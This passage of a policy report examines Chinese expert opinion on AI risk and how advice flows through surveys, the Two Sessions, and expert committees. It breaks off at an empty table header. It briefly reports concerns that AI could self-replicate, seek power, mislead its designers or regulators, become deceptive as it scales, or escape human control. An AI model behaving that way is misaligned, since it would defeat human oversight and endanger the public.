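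Other experts object to how China is spending money on AI. Tan Tieniu, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned at the Two Sessions that provinces and cities did not all need to build the same things and could end up with overcapacity and bad debts. Pan Helin, an economist on an expert committee of the industry ministry, has said the same about tax breaks and direct investment by local governments. Wu Xiaoying, an economist at Peking University, points out that heavy investment in AI has not yet raised productivity across the economy. A government could reduce duplication, as Tan and Pan ask, without slowing the leading laboratories.

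Robin Li, chief executive of Baidu, called the repeated development of foundation models a "tremendous waste of social resources". He wanted developers to rely on a few of these large, general models and build many applications on them. He was arguing for faster adoption, which also suited Baidu's interests because the company had its own foundation model to offer.

Fu argues that the leadership is increasingly taking the sceptics' concerns into account. His best evidence is that Xi asked in July 2025 whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Xi's question closely resembles what Tan and Pan said, but the timing is weak evidence that they influenced him. Fu's quotation from Pan dates from late August, after *People's Daily* had printed Xi's question. Tan probably spoke before Xi, since the Two Sessions are in March. But China had already built too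 much capacity in solar panels and electric vehicles, so Xi could have worried about a repeat in AI without hearing it from an AI expert.

### Jobs and inequality

The experts who worry about jobs are mainly economists, and their fears do not depend on AGI. Cai Fang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, points to China's rapid installation of industrial robots, which has already displaced workers, and says the gains from new technology do not trickle down into employment. Nie Huihua, of Renmin University, says AI adoption benefits business owners rather than their workers. Huang Yiping, who heads Peking University's National School of Development, cites Samsung's unmanned factories and fears that workers may lose a stable income.

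These economists tend to ask for help for workers, not for slower AI. Li Tao, a dean at Beijing Normal University, called for an "employment-first" strategy with better unemployment insurance and pensions. He did so in *Qiushi*, the Party's journal, so the subject was clearly open for discussion. The Five-Year Plan later included labour-market monitoring and retraining. These measures fit what the economists wanted, but any government expecting rapid automation might have added them. Fu thinks Xi's dislike of Western-style welfare will limit how far the leadership goes.

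Fu quotes only a phrase or two from most of the sceptics and economists. These quotations show what worries each person, but not how strongly they feel about it or what they would give up to prevent it.

### Experts who hold more than one view

Huang Tiejun fears losing control of AI but also partly supports continuing to develop it. In a 2025 interview, he said that people shouldn't blunt a spear because it is too sharp, but should build stronger shields. He did not withdraw his earlier support for a pause, although the two positions are hard to reconcile. He has also described AGI as a future "guardian" of human civilisation.

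Zeng Yi warns about extinction while working on his own general AI platform, which he models on the brain. According to Hannas and colleagues, his team believes that only AI with a brain-like structure can be truly beneficial to humans. Zhu Songchun directs a state-backed programme to develop AGI, so his attacks on language models are partly an argument for funding a different approach. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who founded the model developer Zhipu, builds language models and expects them to keep improving as they get larger. But he thinks that human-level AI will also have to interact with the physical world.

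A translator at CSET notes that Chinese writers usually use their term for AGI to mean a broadly capable system rather than a humanlike one. Zhu must still mean something well beyond today's products, since he thinks existing large models cannot reach AGI.

Yao and Zhu disagree about where dangerous AI is likely to come from, which matters for regulation. Yao expects large models to become deceptive as they improve. If he is right, regulators should concentrate on the companies training the biggest ones. Zhu expects those companies to hit a limit. In that case, a dangerous system is more likely to come from a brain-inspired or robotics project that rules for language models might not cover.

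### What the surveys measure

Fu calls scepticism about language models the "prevailing consensus" and cites a survey that researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences published on 12 March 2023. This appears to be Zeng and Sun's *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (2023), which has the same date and institution. Zeng and Sun asked about "strong AI" rather than language models. They defined strong AI as AGI and superintelligence together, and most respondents wanted it. Fu notes that the data predates China's first chatbot, but the larger problem is that it does not support his claim.

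A more recent survey by Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, covers students at China's two leading universities. The table compares it with the other two studies.

| Study | Who or what, and when | Subject | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Sun | 1,032 people who answered an open online questionnaire, May to July 2021 | Whether strong AI is possible, dangerous and worth developing | 68% saw a risk to human existence; 77% wanted it developed |
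| Hannas and colleagues | Statements by leading scientists, and 63 papers from 2021 onwards | Whether language models can lead to general AI | Widespread doubt that they can do so alone |
| Corvino and Li | 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, April 2024 | Benefits and risks of AI | 80% expected more good than harm |

Zeng and Sun's survey is the only one of the three with a figure for researchers' views on existential risk. Of the 63 people in the sample with honours from Chinese AI and computing bodies, 72% saw a risk to human existence and 79% wanted strong AI developed, so at least about half must have held both views. In the whole sample the overlap was at least 45%, assuming that nearly everyone answered both questions. The combination of fear and ambition in Huang and Zeng was evidently common among respondents.

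The 68% figure does not show how common fear of extinction is among Chinese AI researchers today. The team distributed the survey through WeChat, China's main messaging app, and only 29% of respondents were AI scholars or developers. These professionals were less likely than other respondents to see an existential risk. Respondents gave no probability or date for the danger, so someone who saw a tiny chance of disaster in the next century could have answered yes. The survey also took place more than a year before ChatGPT's release, and respondents' most common estimate for the arrival of strong AI was 2050.

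Hannas and colleagues searched for Chinese criticism of language models rather than polling researchers. They found a lot of it, which proves that the view is respectable but not that most researchers share it. They chose 24 of the 63 papers as examples of work on the models' problems, but one of these, on cheaper ways to adapt language models, may simply have been an attempt to improve the technology. The study appeared in January 2025, when DeepSeek's breakthrough was just becoming known, so some of the scientists may have changed their minds since.

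Most of the students in Corvino and Li's *Survey* were not yet researchers, though they may become researchers. They ranked AI last among the possible causes of human extinction, while 85% wanted the government to regulate it. The journal China Brief published these results and a comparison with a poll by Zeng's centre, in which 27.4% supported a pause on giant AI experiments. Support for a pause is a poor measure of fear, because someone could take the danger seriously and still think a pause would fail.

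### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The clearest Chinese endorsements of strict controls come from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Yao, Zhang Yaqin (a former Baidu president now at Tsinghua), the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of Berkeley convened the first near Oxford in October 2023. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* reports that the participants called for coordinated global action to prevent "uncontrolled frontier AI development".

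The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced the most specific demands. Huang and Xue Lan took part, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories said that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
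- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other lines.

The ban on self-improvement without approval would cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human involvement. The signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and to deny market access to products from countries whose rules did not meet a global standard. They put the burden of proof on developers and asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The AI security passage in China's Five-Year Plan contains no requirements this demanding.

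In Venice that September, the group called for AI safety institutes, emergency preparedness and ways to verify developers' safety claims in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a web page about the series, lists Yao as a signatory of the first three statements. Huang and Tang Jie are also signatories. A fourth meeting in July 2025 led to what Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) calls the "Shanghai Consensus".

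At the fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, the scientists turned mainly to misuse. Yao and Zhang Yaqin were among the signatories, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The group expected people with very few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and biological misuse to follow soon after. The declaration mentions loss of control near the end, and describes the problems in cybersecurity as a warning about this and other later risks.

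One of the London recommendations fits poorly with Chinese policy. The signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds for dangerous cyber capabilities. A legal agreement, not just a voluntary promise, would require developers to test any model that crossed a threshold before releasing it, and perhaps to delay the release. The signatories considered this especially important for models whose weights are published, but Xi renewed his support for open-source AI in Shanghai three months later.

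The dialogues show that some of China's most senior scientists will sign statements calling for strict limits. But the organisers bring together people who already take the risks seriously, so the signatures are weak evidence of what Chinese scientists in general think. Each statement is also negotiated, so the signatures don't show which demands Yao or Huang would press on an official in Beijing.

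### Western safety writing in Chinese

Chinese readers also get arguments about AI risk from translated Western essays. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) draws on 61 mainland sources about four of them. Two were *AI 2027*, a scenario about an American-Chinese race to superintelligence, and *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic. Each of these two probably had more than a million Chinese readers. Most of the coverage came from technology and finance outlets. State-affiliated bodies paid little attention, apart from the media outlet *The Paper* and one state-backed think tank.

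Only 43% of the sources covering the four essays mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is central to all four. For Amodei's essay, only 18% did. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial news provider, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm's version replaced the Party with "large state entities".

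Nobody has shown that the state ordered these cuts. Self-censorship by editors and translators is more likely, since the original essays are freely accessible in mainland China and some outlets did discuss the passages on China. Some editors and translators may also have judged that their readers cared more about technology than geopolitics. Because of the cuts, many Chinese readers see the argument that people could lose control of AI without the accompanying argument that the Party could use AI to tighten its control.

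AI Frontiers describes the overall reaction as "serious, sympathetic engagement", which seems too generous because in 85% of the sources the writers took no position on the essays' content. AI Frontiers also suggests that such coverage may influence policymakers, since Sheehan found that Chinese academics and journalists bring foreign ideas into rulemaking. This is plausible, but there is no example of one of these essays changing a Chinese rule.

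### Are the warnings meant for foreigners?

Some Western observers doubt that any of this reflects a real debate inside China. Thomas Mahnken, of an American defence think tank, told Congress in 2025 that he suspected "there is no parallel conversation going on in the PRC". A more cynical view is that Chinese scientists talk about safety to reassure foreigners, or to encourage them to slow down, while China carries on.

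Some of the best-known warnings fit that suspicion. Zeng spoke about extinction at the UN and on a panel with an American senator, and the dialogues exist to bring Chinese and foreign scientists together. From these examples alone, it would be hard to tell what the same people said at home.

But most of the speeches and articles that Elmgren uses are in Chinese and on Chinese platforms. Many were speeches to entirely Chinese audiences in China, and nobody promoted them in English. Huang's 2015 article is especially hard to explain as propaganda for foreigners. It predates the dialogues by eight years and ends with a line from Alan Turing that Huang translated into Classical Chinese. Zhang Bo's 2022 remark about losing control is a less clear case, because he made it at the Wuzhen internet conference, which foreigners also attend.

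The domestic discussion of AI risk is more than a show for foreigners, but it is harder to establish whether all the speakers mean what they say. Elmgren thinks that some experts, especially those who took up the subject recently and have said little of substance, may talk about safety partly to join an international class of farsighted scientists. Chinese experts also generally avoid contradicting the Party, so one who privately wanted China to stop pursuing AGI might keep quiet about it. Some may repeat messages that officials have given them. Experts have more freedom when the leadership has not settled its view, as seems to be the case with loss of control.

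The research at Zhou's and Huang's laboratories is a better test of their sincerity than their public statements. The Shanghai AI Laboratory under Zhou has one of China's largest and best groups of safety researchers, whose work includes tests for dangerous capabilities. BAAI, which Huang chairs, has produced little safety research, although he has called for investing as much in responding to AI's risks as in developing it.

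## How advice passes through the Two Sessions

Experts can formally seek changes to AI policy every March, when the NPC, China's legislature, and the CPPCC, its advisory body, meet in Beijing. Some of the country's best-known AI scientists and technology executives are members of one or the other. Members can submit written requests, and a ministry or other official body must answer those that pass a screening. A request is much more likely to get an answer than to change policy, partly because the leadership settles the main documents before the meetings open.

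### Is there an AI expert group?

The Two Sessions do not appear to have a single group of AI experts attached to them. People who refer to such a group could mean the specialists among the CPPCC's members, one of the CPPCC's committees, or the people whom planners consult on the Five-Year Plan.

The CPPCC takes its members from political parties, people's organisations and "various sectors of society", according to Xinhua's *China's top political advisory body starts annual session* (2026). They include Zhu Songchun, who wants a national AGI programme, and Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business and now directs a research laboratory in Zhejiang. Zhou Hongyi and Qi Xiangdong, who run rival cybersecurity companies, are also members. Each can file proposals, but they don't form a panel on AI. Gao Wen, the Peking University computer scientist, works under different rules because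 he is an NPC deputy.

The CPPCC's special committees are permanent bodies inside the conference. The most relevant here is the Committee on Proposals, which manages paperwork and does some research. It organised nine inspections and surveys in 2025, according to the CPPCC National Committee's *2025 highlights* (2026). It also held sessions on subjects from the digital economy to care for veterans. Its staff can affect how far an AI proposal gets, but they are not AI specialists giving a technical opinion.

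The planning law requires a report from specialists for the Five-Year Plan, but the final text in Wei's comparison does not create a standing committee to write it. The law also does not list the report among the papers that the State Council must send to the NPC, so deputies could vote on a plan without seeing the report. The law took effect too late to bind the drafters of the current plan.

Those drafters had other sources of advice. The planning ministry, the NDRC, invited bids on 74 research questions and announced winning teams for 65 of them, according to China Policy (2025), a Beijing consultancy. Fourteen questions concerned science and technology. Universities received 29 of the assignments, including nine for Peking and Tsinghua universities, while the NDRC's own units received 16. Because the ministry chose both the questions and the researchers, a researcher could more easily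 advise it on how to reach a goal than persuade it that the goal was wrong.

### What happens to a proposal

A single CPPCC member can submit a proposal. So can the parties and people's organisations in the conference, its special committees, its sectors and small groups of members during the annual meeting. These categories come from Guizhou province's rules on CPPCC proposals, which were last revised in 2024 and are based on the national rules. A committee screens each proposal and decides whether to register it. The Party or state body that receives a registered proposal must deal with it and reply in writing.

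The CPPCC's leaders revised the national rules in August 2025 and moved submission and screening online. Staff now try harder to merge similar proposals, so that fewer have to be split among several ministries. This saves officials work, but it can make one scientist's idea harder to trace, because the text that reaches the ministry may combine several people's requests.

The handover takes place after the Two Sessions end. In 2026 it took place at a meeting on 30 March (CPPCC National Committee, 2026). Shi Taifeng, a Politburo member, spoke, and senior staff from the general offices of the Central Committee and the State Council attended, along with the bodies that would write the replies. A proposal on AI would probably go to the NDRC, the science ministry or the industry ministry, since all three sent officials to the CPPCC's AI meeting later that year.

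Most proposals get routine treatment. In 2025 the CPPCC chose 76 as "key proposals" for closer supervision. Its staff rewrote others as short reports on public opinion and sent 450 of these reports to higher levels that year. The reports give an expert a second way to reach senior officials, who may read one before a ministry answers the original proposal.

The CPPCC received 5,992 proposals in 2025, registered 5,061 and had a "handling rate" of 99.9%, according to CGTN's *CPPCC handled 99.9% of 5,061 registered proposals in 2025* (2026). The rate excludes the 931 proposals that staff did not register, some of which they may have merged with others. It also counts proposals that officials dealt with but did not agree to, including any that a ministry answered by explaining why it would do nothing.

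The State Council's figures come closer to measuring results. Its departments dealt with 4,868 CPPCC proposals and 8,754 suggestions from NPC deputies in 2025, according to CGTN's *SCIO briefing on handling of NPC deputies' suggestions and CPPCC proposals* (2026). They adopted more than 4,900 suggestions and introduced over 2,200 related policy measures. If each document contained one suggestion, officials adopted about 36% of them. But many documents contain several, so the share could be much lower. The departments also judged their own performance, and a ministry can count a suggestion as adopted even if it already planned to do what was suggested.

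In the same year, officials gave feedback or instructions on CPPCC policy proposals and advisory messages 1,057 times, a less flattering but probably more useful figure. A written instruction from a senior official can start work in a ministry, but the total does not show which officials responded, what they asked for or how many of the messages concerned AI.

### Motions and suggestions in the NPC

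An NPC deputy can file a suggestion, which works much like a CPPCC proposal, or join a motion, which formally puts an item such as a new law before the legislature. Motions are rare. The Shanghai delegation submitted three in 2026, along with 142 suggestions, while CPPCC members from the city filed 313 proposals, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China's annual two sessions conclude* (2026).

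Once a request reaches the government, it matters less which of the two bodies it came from. Beijing's municipal rules, in force since 2015, set one procedure for both deputies' suggestions and CPPCC proposals. A motion follows the same procedure if the presidium of the city's congress decides to treat it as a suggestion.

A motion has more formal weight, but it rarely leads directly to a new law. In October 2023 the NPC's Supervisory and Judicial Affairs Committee reported on 37 motions from that year's session. By then, 32 of them concerned laws that were already on the legislature's plans. The committee said it had recommended adding the deputies' topics to the legislative plan, so some motions may have helped to put them there, but deputies may also have mostly asked for laws that were coming anyway.

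### Consultation outside March

The CPPCC held 98 consultative events in 2025. In these smaller meetings, members can talk to officials instead of waiting for a letter. On 31 July 2026, the CPPCC devoted one of its biweekly meetings to AI Plus. Wang Huning, the CPPCC chairman and a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, presided. Twelve members spoke, and officials from the NDRC and the science and industry ministries briefed them and gave their own views in response, according to the CPPCC National Committee's *CPPCC members discuss advancing 'AI Plus' initiative* (2026).

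This acknowledged consultation gave members direct access to the ministries that carry out the programme and to one of the country's most senior leaders. But Wang set the terms by describing AI Plus as a major strategic decision by the Central Committee and asking members to help implement it. Within that limit, he invited suggestions on independent innovation, applications and risk prevention, and called on scientists and entrepreneurs to do more.

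The members supported widespread use of AI. They also wanted regular risk monitoring and early warning, and said that officials should safeguard the "bottom line" of AI *anquan* (safety or security). Monitoring and early warning were already in the Five-Year Plan, so the members were repeating the leadership's own language. The official account merges the twelve speeches into a consensus, so readers can't tell whether any speaker warned about loss of control or asked for limits on AGI research.

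Some members can speak to Xi directly. China Information News (2026) reported that on 6 March 2026 he joined a discussion with members from two of China's minor parties and from the health and welfare sectors. Six members spoke, on subjects including local medical care, new drugs and materials technology. AI was not among the subjects listed. Xi's choice of group largely determined the subjects he heard about.

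### Why March is too late for the plan

The experts' proposals of March 2026 came too late to explain any matching content in the Five-Year Plan that the NPC approved that month. Most of the table below comes from Xi's *Explanation of the Recommendations of the Central Committee* (2025), a speech in which he told the October plenum how the Party had drafted its recommendations for the plan.

| Date | Step | Whose advice could reach the drafters |
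|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Politburo put the plan on the agenda; the Central Committee asked for opinions | Selected Party members and people outside the Party |
| February 2025 | A drafting group led by Xi began work; six teams went to 12 provincial-level regions | Local officials, and departments studying 35 topics |
| March 2025 | CPPCC members filed proposals about the coming plan | CPPCC members |
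| April 2025 onwards | Xi held a symposium with local leaders; Li Qiang then held three more | Economists, scientists and grassroots representatives |
| August 2025 | The Party circulated a draft; the CPPCC's Standing Committee discussed the plan | Retired leaders, minor parties, business leaders and CPPCC members |
| October 2025 | The plenum considered the recommendations | Central Committee members |
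| December 2025 | Li Qiang chaired a meeting on the government's full draft | Ministries, and anyone they consulted |
| 12 March 2026 | The NPC session ended, with the plan approved | NPC deputies reviewing the text |
| 30 March 2026 | The CPPCC handed over its 2026 proposals | Nobody, as far as the plan was concerned |

CPPCC members filed their 2026 proposals when the plan was almost finished, and the proposals were handed over 18 days after the plan was approved. NPC deputies could still have asked for late edits, but a new demand from a CPPCC scientist had no realistic chance of being included.

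The CPPCC National Committee says it reported opinions on the plan from the March 2025 proposals and turned more than 20 of them into special articles. Those proposals came soon after drafting of the plan started, so they are much more likely to have influenced it than anything filed a year later.

CPPCC members had another chance to advise on the 15th Five-Year Plan in August 2025, when fourteen members of its Standing Committee gave their views, according to Xinhua's *CPPCC members discuss drafting of nation's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2025). Wang Huning attended, and Xinhua's *CPPCC members urged to pool wisdom for drafting of 15th Five-Year Plan* (2025) shows that the organisers had also invited Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang. Both men were deputy heads of the group drafting the Party's recommendations, so members had excellent access to the drafters. The Party had circulated its draft only three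 weeks before.

The requests on Xinhua's list include more scientific innovation, higher consumption and closer integration of the digital and "real" economies. These were familiar Party goals, so their presence in the final plan is weak evidence that the requests influenced it. Xi reported that the drafting group made 218 changes based on 452 opinions and suggestions, which is good evidence that consultation altered the text. He did not attribute any change to a named expert or say how many involved AI, and some of the changes were simplifications.

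A proposal left out of the plan can still affect how officials carry out the plan. More detailed plans followed the previous one, and China Policy counted 150 of them in 2022 and about 250 by 2023. It expects a similar number this time, over roughly 18 months. An expert who filed a specific request in March 2026 could influence one of these detailed plans, which have more room for technical detail.

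### Zhu Songchun's AGI proposal in 2023

Zhu Songchun asked China to give AGI the same status as "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the Mao-era programme that built the country's nuclear weapons, missiles and first satellite. According to ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’*, he compared AGI's influence to that of an atomic bomb and said the first country to build a truly general intelligence would hold the "ace in the hole" in technological competition. He wanted the state to plan research centres, industries and investment funds for AGI as one national system.

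This was in March 2023, at the opening session of the current CPPCC. The same ChinaTalk round-up covers a proposal by Zhou Hongyi. *AI大模型技术攻关需产研协同创新* (Peng, 2023) reported the proposal from an interview two days before the session opened.

The Politburo briefly mentioned AGI shortly afterwards, but only the timing suggests that Zhu persuaded it, and timing is the weakest of the four grades of evidence. ChatGPT is a better explanation, since Zhu himself said that many Chinese experts had thought AGI unreachable six months earlier, until ChatGPT made it seem within reach. Politburo members could have read about ChatGPT without reading Zhu's proposal. The term "AGI" was also too common by then to trace their use of it to a particular source.

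The leadership's response also fell far short of Zhu's request. He wanted something like a wartime mobilisation, but the Five-Year Plan three years later contained only half a sentence about "exploring pathways", and the leaders did not publicly adopt his programme. If he influenced them at all, he may have helped make the subject respectable.

Several others at the same session asked for help catching up with the United States. Zhou wanted national open-source projects, and he wanted large companies and research institutes to work together as China's own "Microsoft + OpenAI". Liu Qingfeng, an NPC deputy who heads the voice-recognition company iFlytek, asked for public computing and data platforms. Kou Gang, a professor in Chengdu, wanted a national network to link computing centres that were working separately.

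Later policy moved toward all three requests, with more support for open source, data and shared computing power. But so many people wanted these things that the change can't be credited to any one of them. Liu and Zhou also stood to gain from what they proposed. That doesn't make their advice wrong, but it means a company's request for subsidies can pass through the Two Sessions in the same form as a scientist's disinterested opinion.

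The risks raised in ChinaTalk's round-up were mostly practical, and nobody in it asked for limits on AGI research. Kou worried about false information, copyright and leaks of personal data, and Qi Xiangdong expected AI to turn ordinary people into hackers. Lian Yuming, another CPPCC member, wanted better legal protection for data rights and said people need not fear AI replacing them.

### Regulation and the 2025 session

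By March 2025, technology leaders were raising more specific problems, which a ministry could assign to someone. The title of a company blog post, *The Government Work Report Mentioned "artificial Intelligence +" Again* (zhaorui, 2025), lists medical AI, the faking of faces and voices, and "illusions", meaning false statements that language models produce.

Some members reportedly also warned against overregulation in 2025. This case is the hardest to assess because a general warning has no distinctive wording to look for in later rules. They were supporting a course the leadership had chosen two years earlier, when it softened its generative AI rules, so the timing shows at most that nobody contradicted them.

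Gao Wen made a more balanced version of the argument in 2026, saying that officials should neither leave new technologies unchecked nor stifle them with too much regulation, according to Economic Daily's *Balancing AI Innovation and Governance* (2026). Almost any AI policy short of a ban or complete freedom would fit this advice, so his remark can't help establish influence either.

### Security requests in 2026

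The security proposals of 2026 were closer to the scientists' worries about loss of control. According to AI Safety in China, Qi warned that AI with "superhuman" abilities and broad permissions could escape human control and make cyberattacks much easier. Zhou warned about "hacker agents". Zong Qiang, an NPC deputy from China Telecom, said that AI-written malicious code and live voice deepfakes were making some frauds almost certain to succeed, and he wanted a dedicated law. All three wanted to use AI for cyber defence.

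Zhou and Qi sell cybersecurity, so their remedy would bring them business. Qi's concern about hackers is at least consistent. He also raised it in 2023, when he preferred combining people and machines to relying on "defeating AI with AI".

The industry minister, Li Lecheng, said at the same Two Sessions that AI must "remain under the control of people". This sounds like a reply to Qi, but both may have been responding to the same news, and neither remark is distinctive enough to trace. Given the timing described above, the Five-Year Plan's passages on risk cannot have come from that March's proposals.

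Qi may have had a chance to influence the plan before 2026. He is a vice-chairman of the All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce, which represents private business, and Xi said that the Party had asked the federation's leaders in August 2025 for their opinions on the draft. Xi did not name those who replied, so it is unclear whether Qi was one of them, and there is no evidence of what he would have written about AI. Still, that consultation is a better starting point for establishing his influence than his speech in March.

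Miao Wei's case is different because he used to run the industry ministry. Now on the CPPCC's Standing Committee, he published a long article in *People's Daily* calling for stronger laws, controlled trials of AI products and an emergency system shared by several departments, with regular drills. Because this was a newspaper article and not a proposal, no ministry necessarily had to answer it. Xi had also called for emergency preparation almost a year earlier, so Miao's more distinctive idea is drills run by several departments. If these drills appear in a later rule, there will be some reason to look for a connection, though Miao's old colleagues in the ministry could have given him the idea.

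### Employment-impact assessments

Ma Yide, a law dean and NPC deputy, proposed in 2026 a system for assessing AI's effects on jobs, modelled on environmental impact assessment. Companies that planned to replace many workers with AI would have to study the effects beforehand and monitor them afterwards. If a project destroyed more jobs than it created, the company would have to pay for retraining and help workers find new jobs. Ma also wanted a special category of unemployment insurance for people who lose work to technology, possibly with a levy on heavy users of AI.

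China Policy's *Two Sessions delegate proposes AI employment impact assessments* (2026) reports that the October 2025 plenum called for better employment-impact assessment in response to new technology, and that the labour ministry announced in January 2026 that it would issue documents on AI and jobs. Ma was therefore developing the leadership's idea when he used the phrase in March, and the shared wording is evidence that the leaders influenced him.

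Ma's details are more interesting than the phrase because the plenum's line did not commit the government to making companies pay for retraining or to adding a new test to unemployment insurance. If the ministry's documents include those features, Ma will have a better claim to influence than most of the people above. Economists had been making related demands for years, so showing that the features came from Ma would also require the ministry's reply to him or an account from someone involved in the drafting.

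### Display or information?

One view is that the Two Sessions exist mainly to display decisions already made. The NPC's spokesman, Lou Qinjian, came close to saying this before the 2026 meeting, when he explained that the process would turn the Party's propositions into "national will" (CGTN, 2026). Experts often help present these decisions. In China Daily's *China's AI development strategy focuses on societal impact and economic growth* (2026), Wang Jian explained the Work Report's line on AI and employment and praised the thinking behind it, without suggesting any changes.

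The effort that officials put into collecting opinions suggests that they want real information. They would hardly need a drafting group to sort through 452 opinions if they wanted only praise. The CPPCC also cites results outside AI. Its members spent five years checking how officials carried out policies for veterans, and the CPPCC National Committee says that parts of their work entered several official documents, including a national plan for veterans' services. This is the CPPCC's own account, but it is specific enough to check.

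In *以协商实现治理* (Governing Through Consultation, 2021), Chen Zhouwang and Zhao Wenjie of Fudan University studied proposals that Shanghai's CPPCC published on its website between 2012 and 2020. They found that proposals could bring public opinion to officials when a policy was starting, offer precise remedies while officials were writing it, and help improve it afterwards. They also found that some kinds of members and some subjects dominated, and that members who filed many proposals did not necessarily file good ones. The CPPCC chose which proposals to publish, so the sample probably makes the system look better than it is.

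Both views seem right about different parts of the process. The leadership chooses the direction and often the topic, and members are most useful when they report a problem or suggest a practical remedy within that direction. A planner in Beijing might not know, for example, about the computing centres Kou described that couldn't work together. Qi knows more about hacking than most ministers. Leaders have good reason to want such reports from outside the ministries, because ministry officials may prefer to report success.

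The Two Sessions look much weaker as a way to challenge the direction of AI policy. None of the AI proposals described here asked the government to slow work on AGI, although Huang Tiejun and other senior scientists have elsewhere supported a pause or strict limits. Perhaps no member wanted to ask, or perhaps one did and the proposal was among the thousands each year that newspapers never mention.

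## Expert committees and the drafting of rules

Experts have a better chance of changing AI policy in the bodies that work on it all year than at the meetings each March. Two national committees advise on strategy and governance, state research institutes lend their staff to ministries, and a standards committee writes the technical documents that set out what regulators expect of companies. Experts in these bodies have helped to write official guidance on loss of control, but the binding rules still barely address it.

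### The standing bodies

The 2017 AI plan called for a strategic advisory committee to study long-term questions and assess major decisions about AI. The Ministry of Science and Technology set it up that November under Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist and former president of Zhejiang University. Pan had earlier led a Chinese Academy of Engineering study on "AI 2.0", so he may have influenced the plan before the ministry asked him to advise on carrying it out. Gao Wen is also a member, which shows that he has access to the ministry but not what he tells it, since the committee publishes little of its advice.

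Xue Lan's committee has left more of a public record. The same ministry founded the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee in 2019 to work on ethics and rules, with Xue as chair and Zeng Yi as a member. The committee published eight governance principles in June 2019 and a set of ethical norms in 2021.

One of the 2021 norms is to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The phrase reappears in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in 2023, and Xi made the same point in Shanghai in 2026. The committee used it first, which is better evidence of influence than most shared wording. But anyone might choose this phrase, and ministry officials may have written it themselves.

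The committee's sponsor, the science ministry, had limited influence over AI rules. Sheehan points out that it issued high-level principles but did not sign the rules on recommendation algorithms or deep synthesis. It did sign the generative AI measures in 2023, as one of seven signatories.

The research institutes have fewer famous experts but more routine contact with regulators. In November 2025 the industry ministry's institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), reported on tests of fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and rated two as high-risk, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code. Officials can base a rule on a finding like that much more easily than on a warning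 about extinction.

CAICT's writing follows the leadership's priorities closely. Its January 2026 blue book on AI safety governance opens with the State Council's AI Plus opinion and argues that industry needs a "safety core" inside its "development flywheel". Researchers who write in these terms can suggest ways to make AI safer but are unlikely to ask whether adoption should slow down.

National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) belongs to China's standards administration and writes its AI guidance under the CAC's direction. Its members include research institutes, universities and companies. A standard from April 2025 covers 31 categories of risk in generative AI services, including banned content, discrimination and unreliable service. In September 2025 TC260 issued an emergency guide that sorts incidents into ten types and four levels of severity. Both documents are advisory,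 but a company that needs a regulator's approval has good reason to follow them.

Zhang and colleagues note that Xue Lan, Andrew Yao and others called for AI "emergency preparedness" in September 2024, three months before TC260 published its first draft of the guide. The timing is only weak evidence that the call influenced the guide, because China's emergency law already divided disaster response into the four phases that TC260 used, so the drafters had a domestic model.

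### How an idea becomes a rule

The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms illustrate Sheehan's four-layer funnel. In 2017 the Party turned against the news apps of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, because algorithms were choosing what people read. Ideology led the Party to see this as a threat to its power to set the public agenda.

After a public outcry over apps that set exploitative and dangerous schedules for delivery workers, officials added protections for those workers. During the 2021 crackdown on big technology platforms, they also added clauses against excessive price discrimination and anti-competitive practices. The CAC put all this into one rule, which the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator also signed.

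In Sheehan's account, the delivery workers' complaint succeeded partly because it could be attached to a rule that the Party already wanted for other reasons. Experts worried about loss of control over AI had no comparable rule to attach their concern to, at least until regulators began to write about AI agents.

An idea can fail at several points. Few scholars will propose something that contradicts Xi's stated wishes, so some ideas probably never reach print. Before the CAC writes a draft, it needs the Central Committee to approve the topic. It then chooses which outside experts to consult. Other ministries can object before they sign. If the CAC publishes the draft for comment, companies and scholars can criticize clauses they think are unworkable. A law must also get through the State Council and the NPC.

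Regulators' inexperience has given outsiders a chance to influence the rules. When CAC officials first met AI companies to discuss their algorithms, they reportedly understood so little of the technical details that the companies' representatives had to explain them with metaphors. Such officials have to rely on others to tell them which requirements are feasible, and the people best able to judge this often work for the companies.

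Sheehan starts from finished rules, which is a good way to find out where a successful idea came from but can't show how many ideas officials dropped. If a scholar asked for limits on AGI research and officials didn't adopt them, the proposal wouldn't appear in the rules Sheehan studied.

### The 2023 generative AI measures

The generative AI measures are the best case for studying expert influence because the CAC published the text before and after consultation. It released the draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. The final version came out on 13 July and took effect on 15 August. These are the main differences:

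| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
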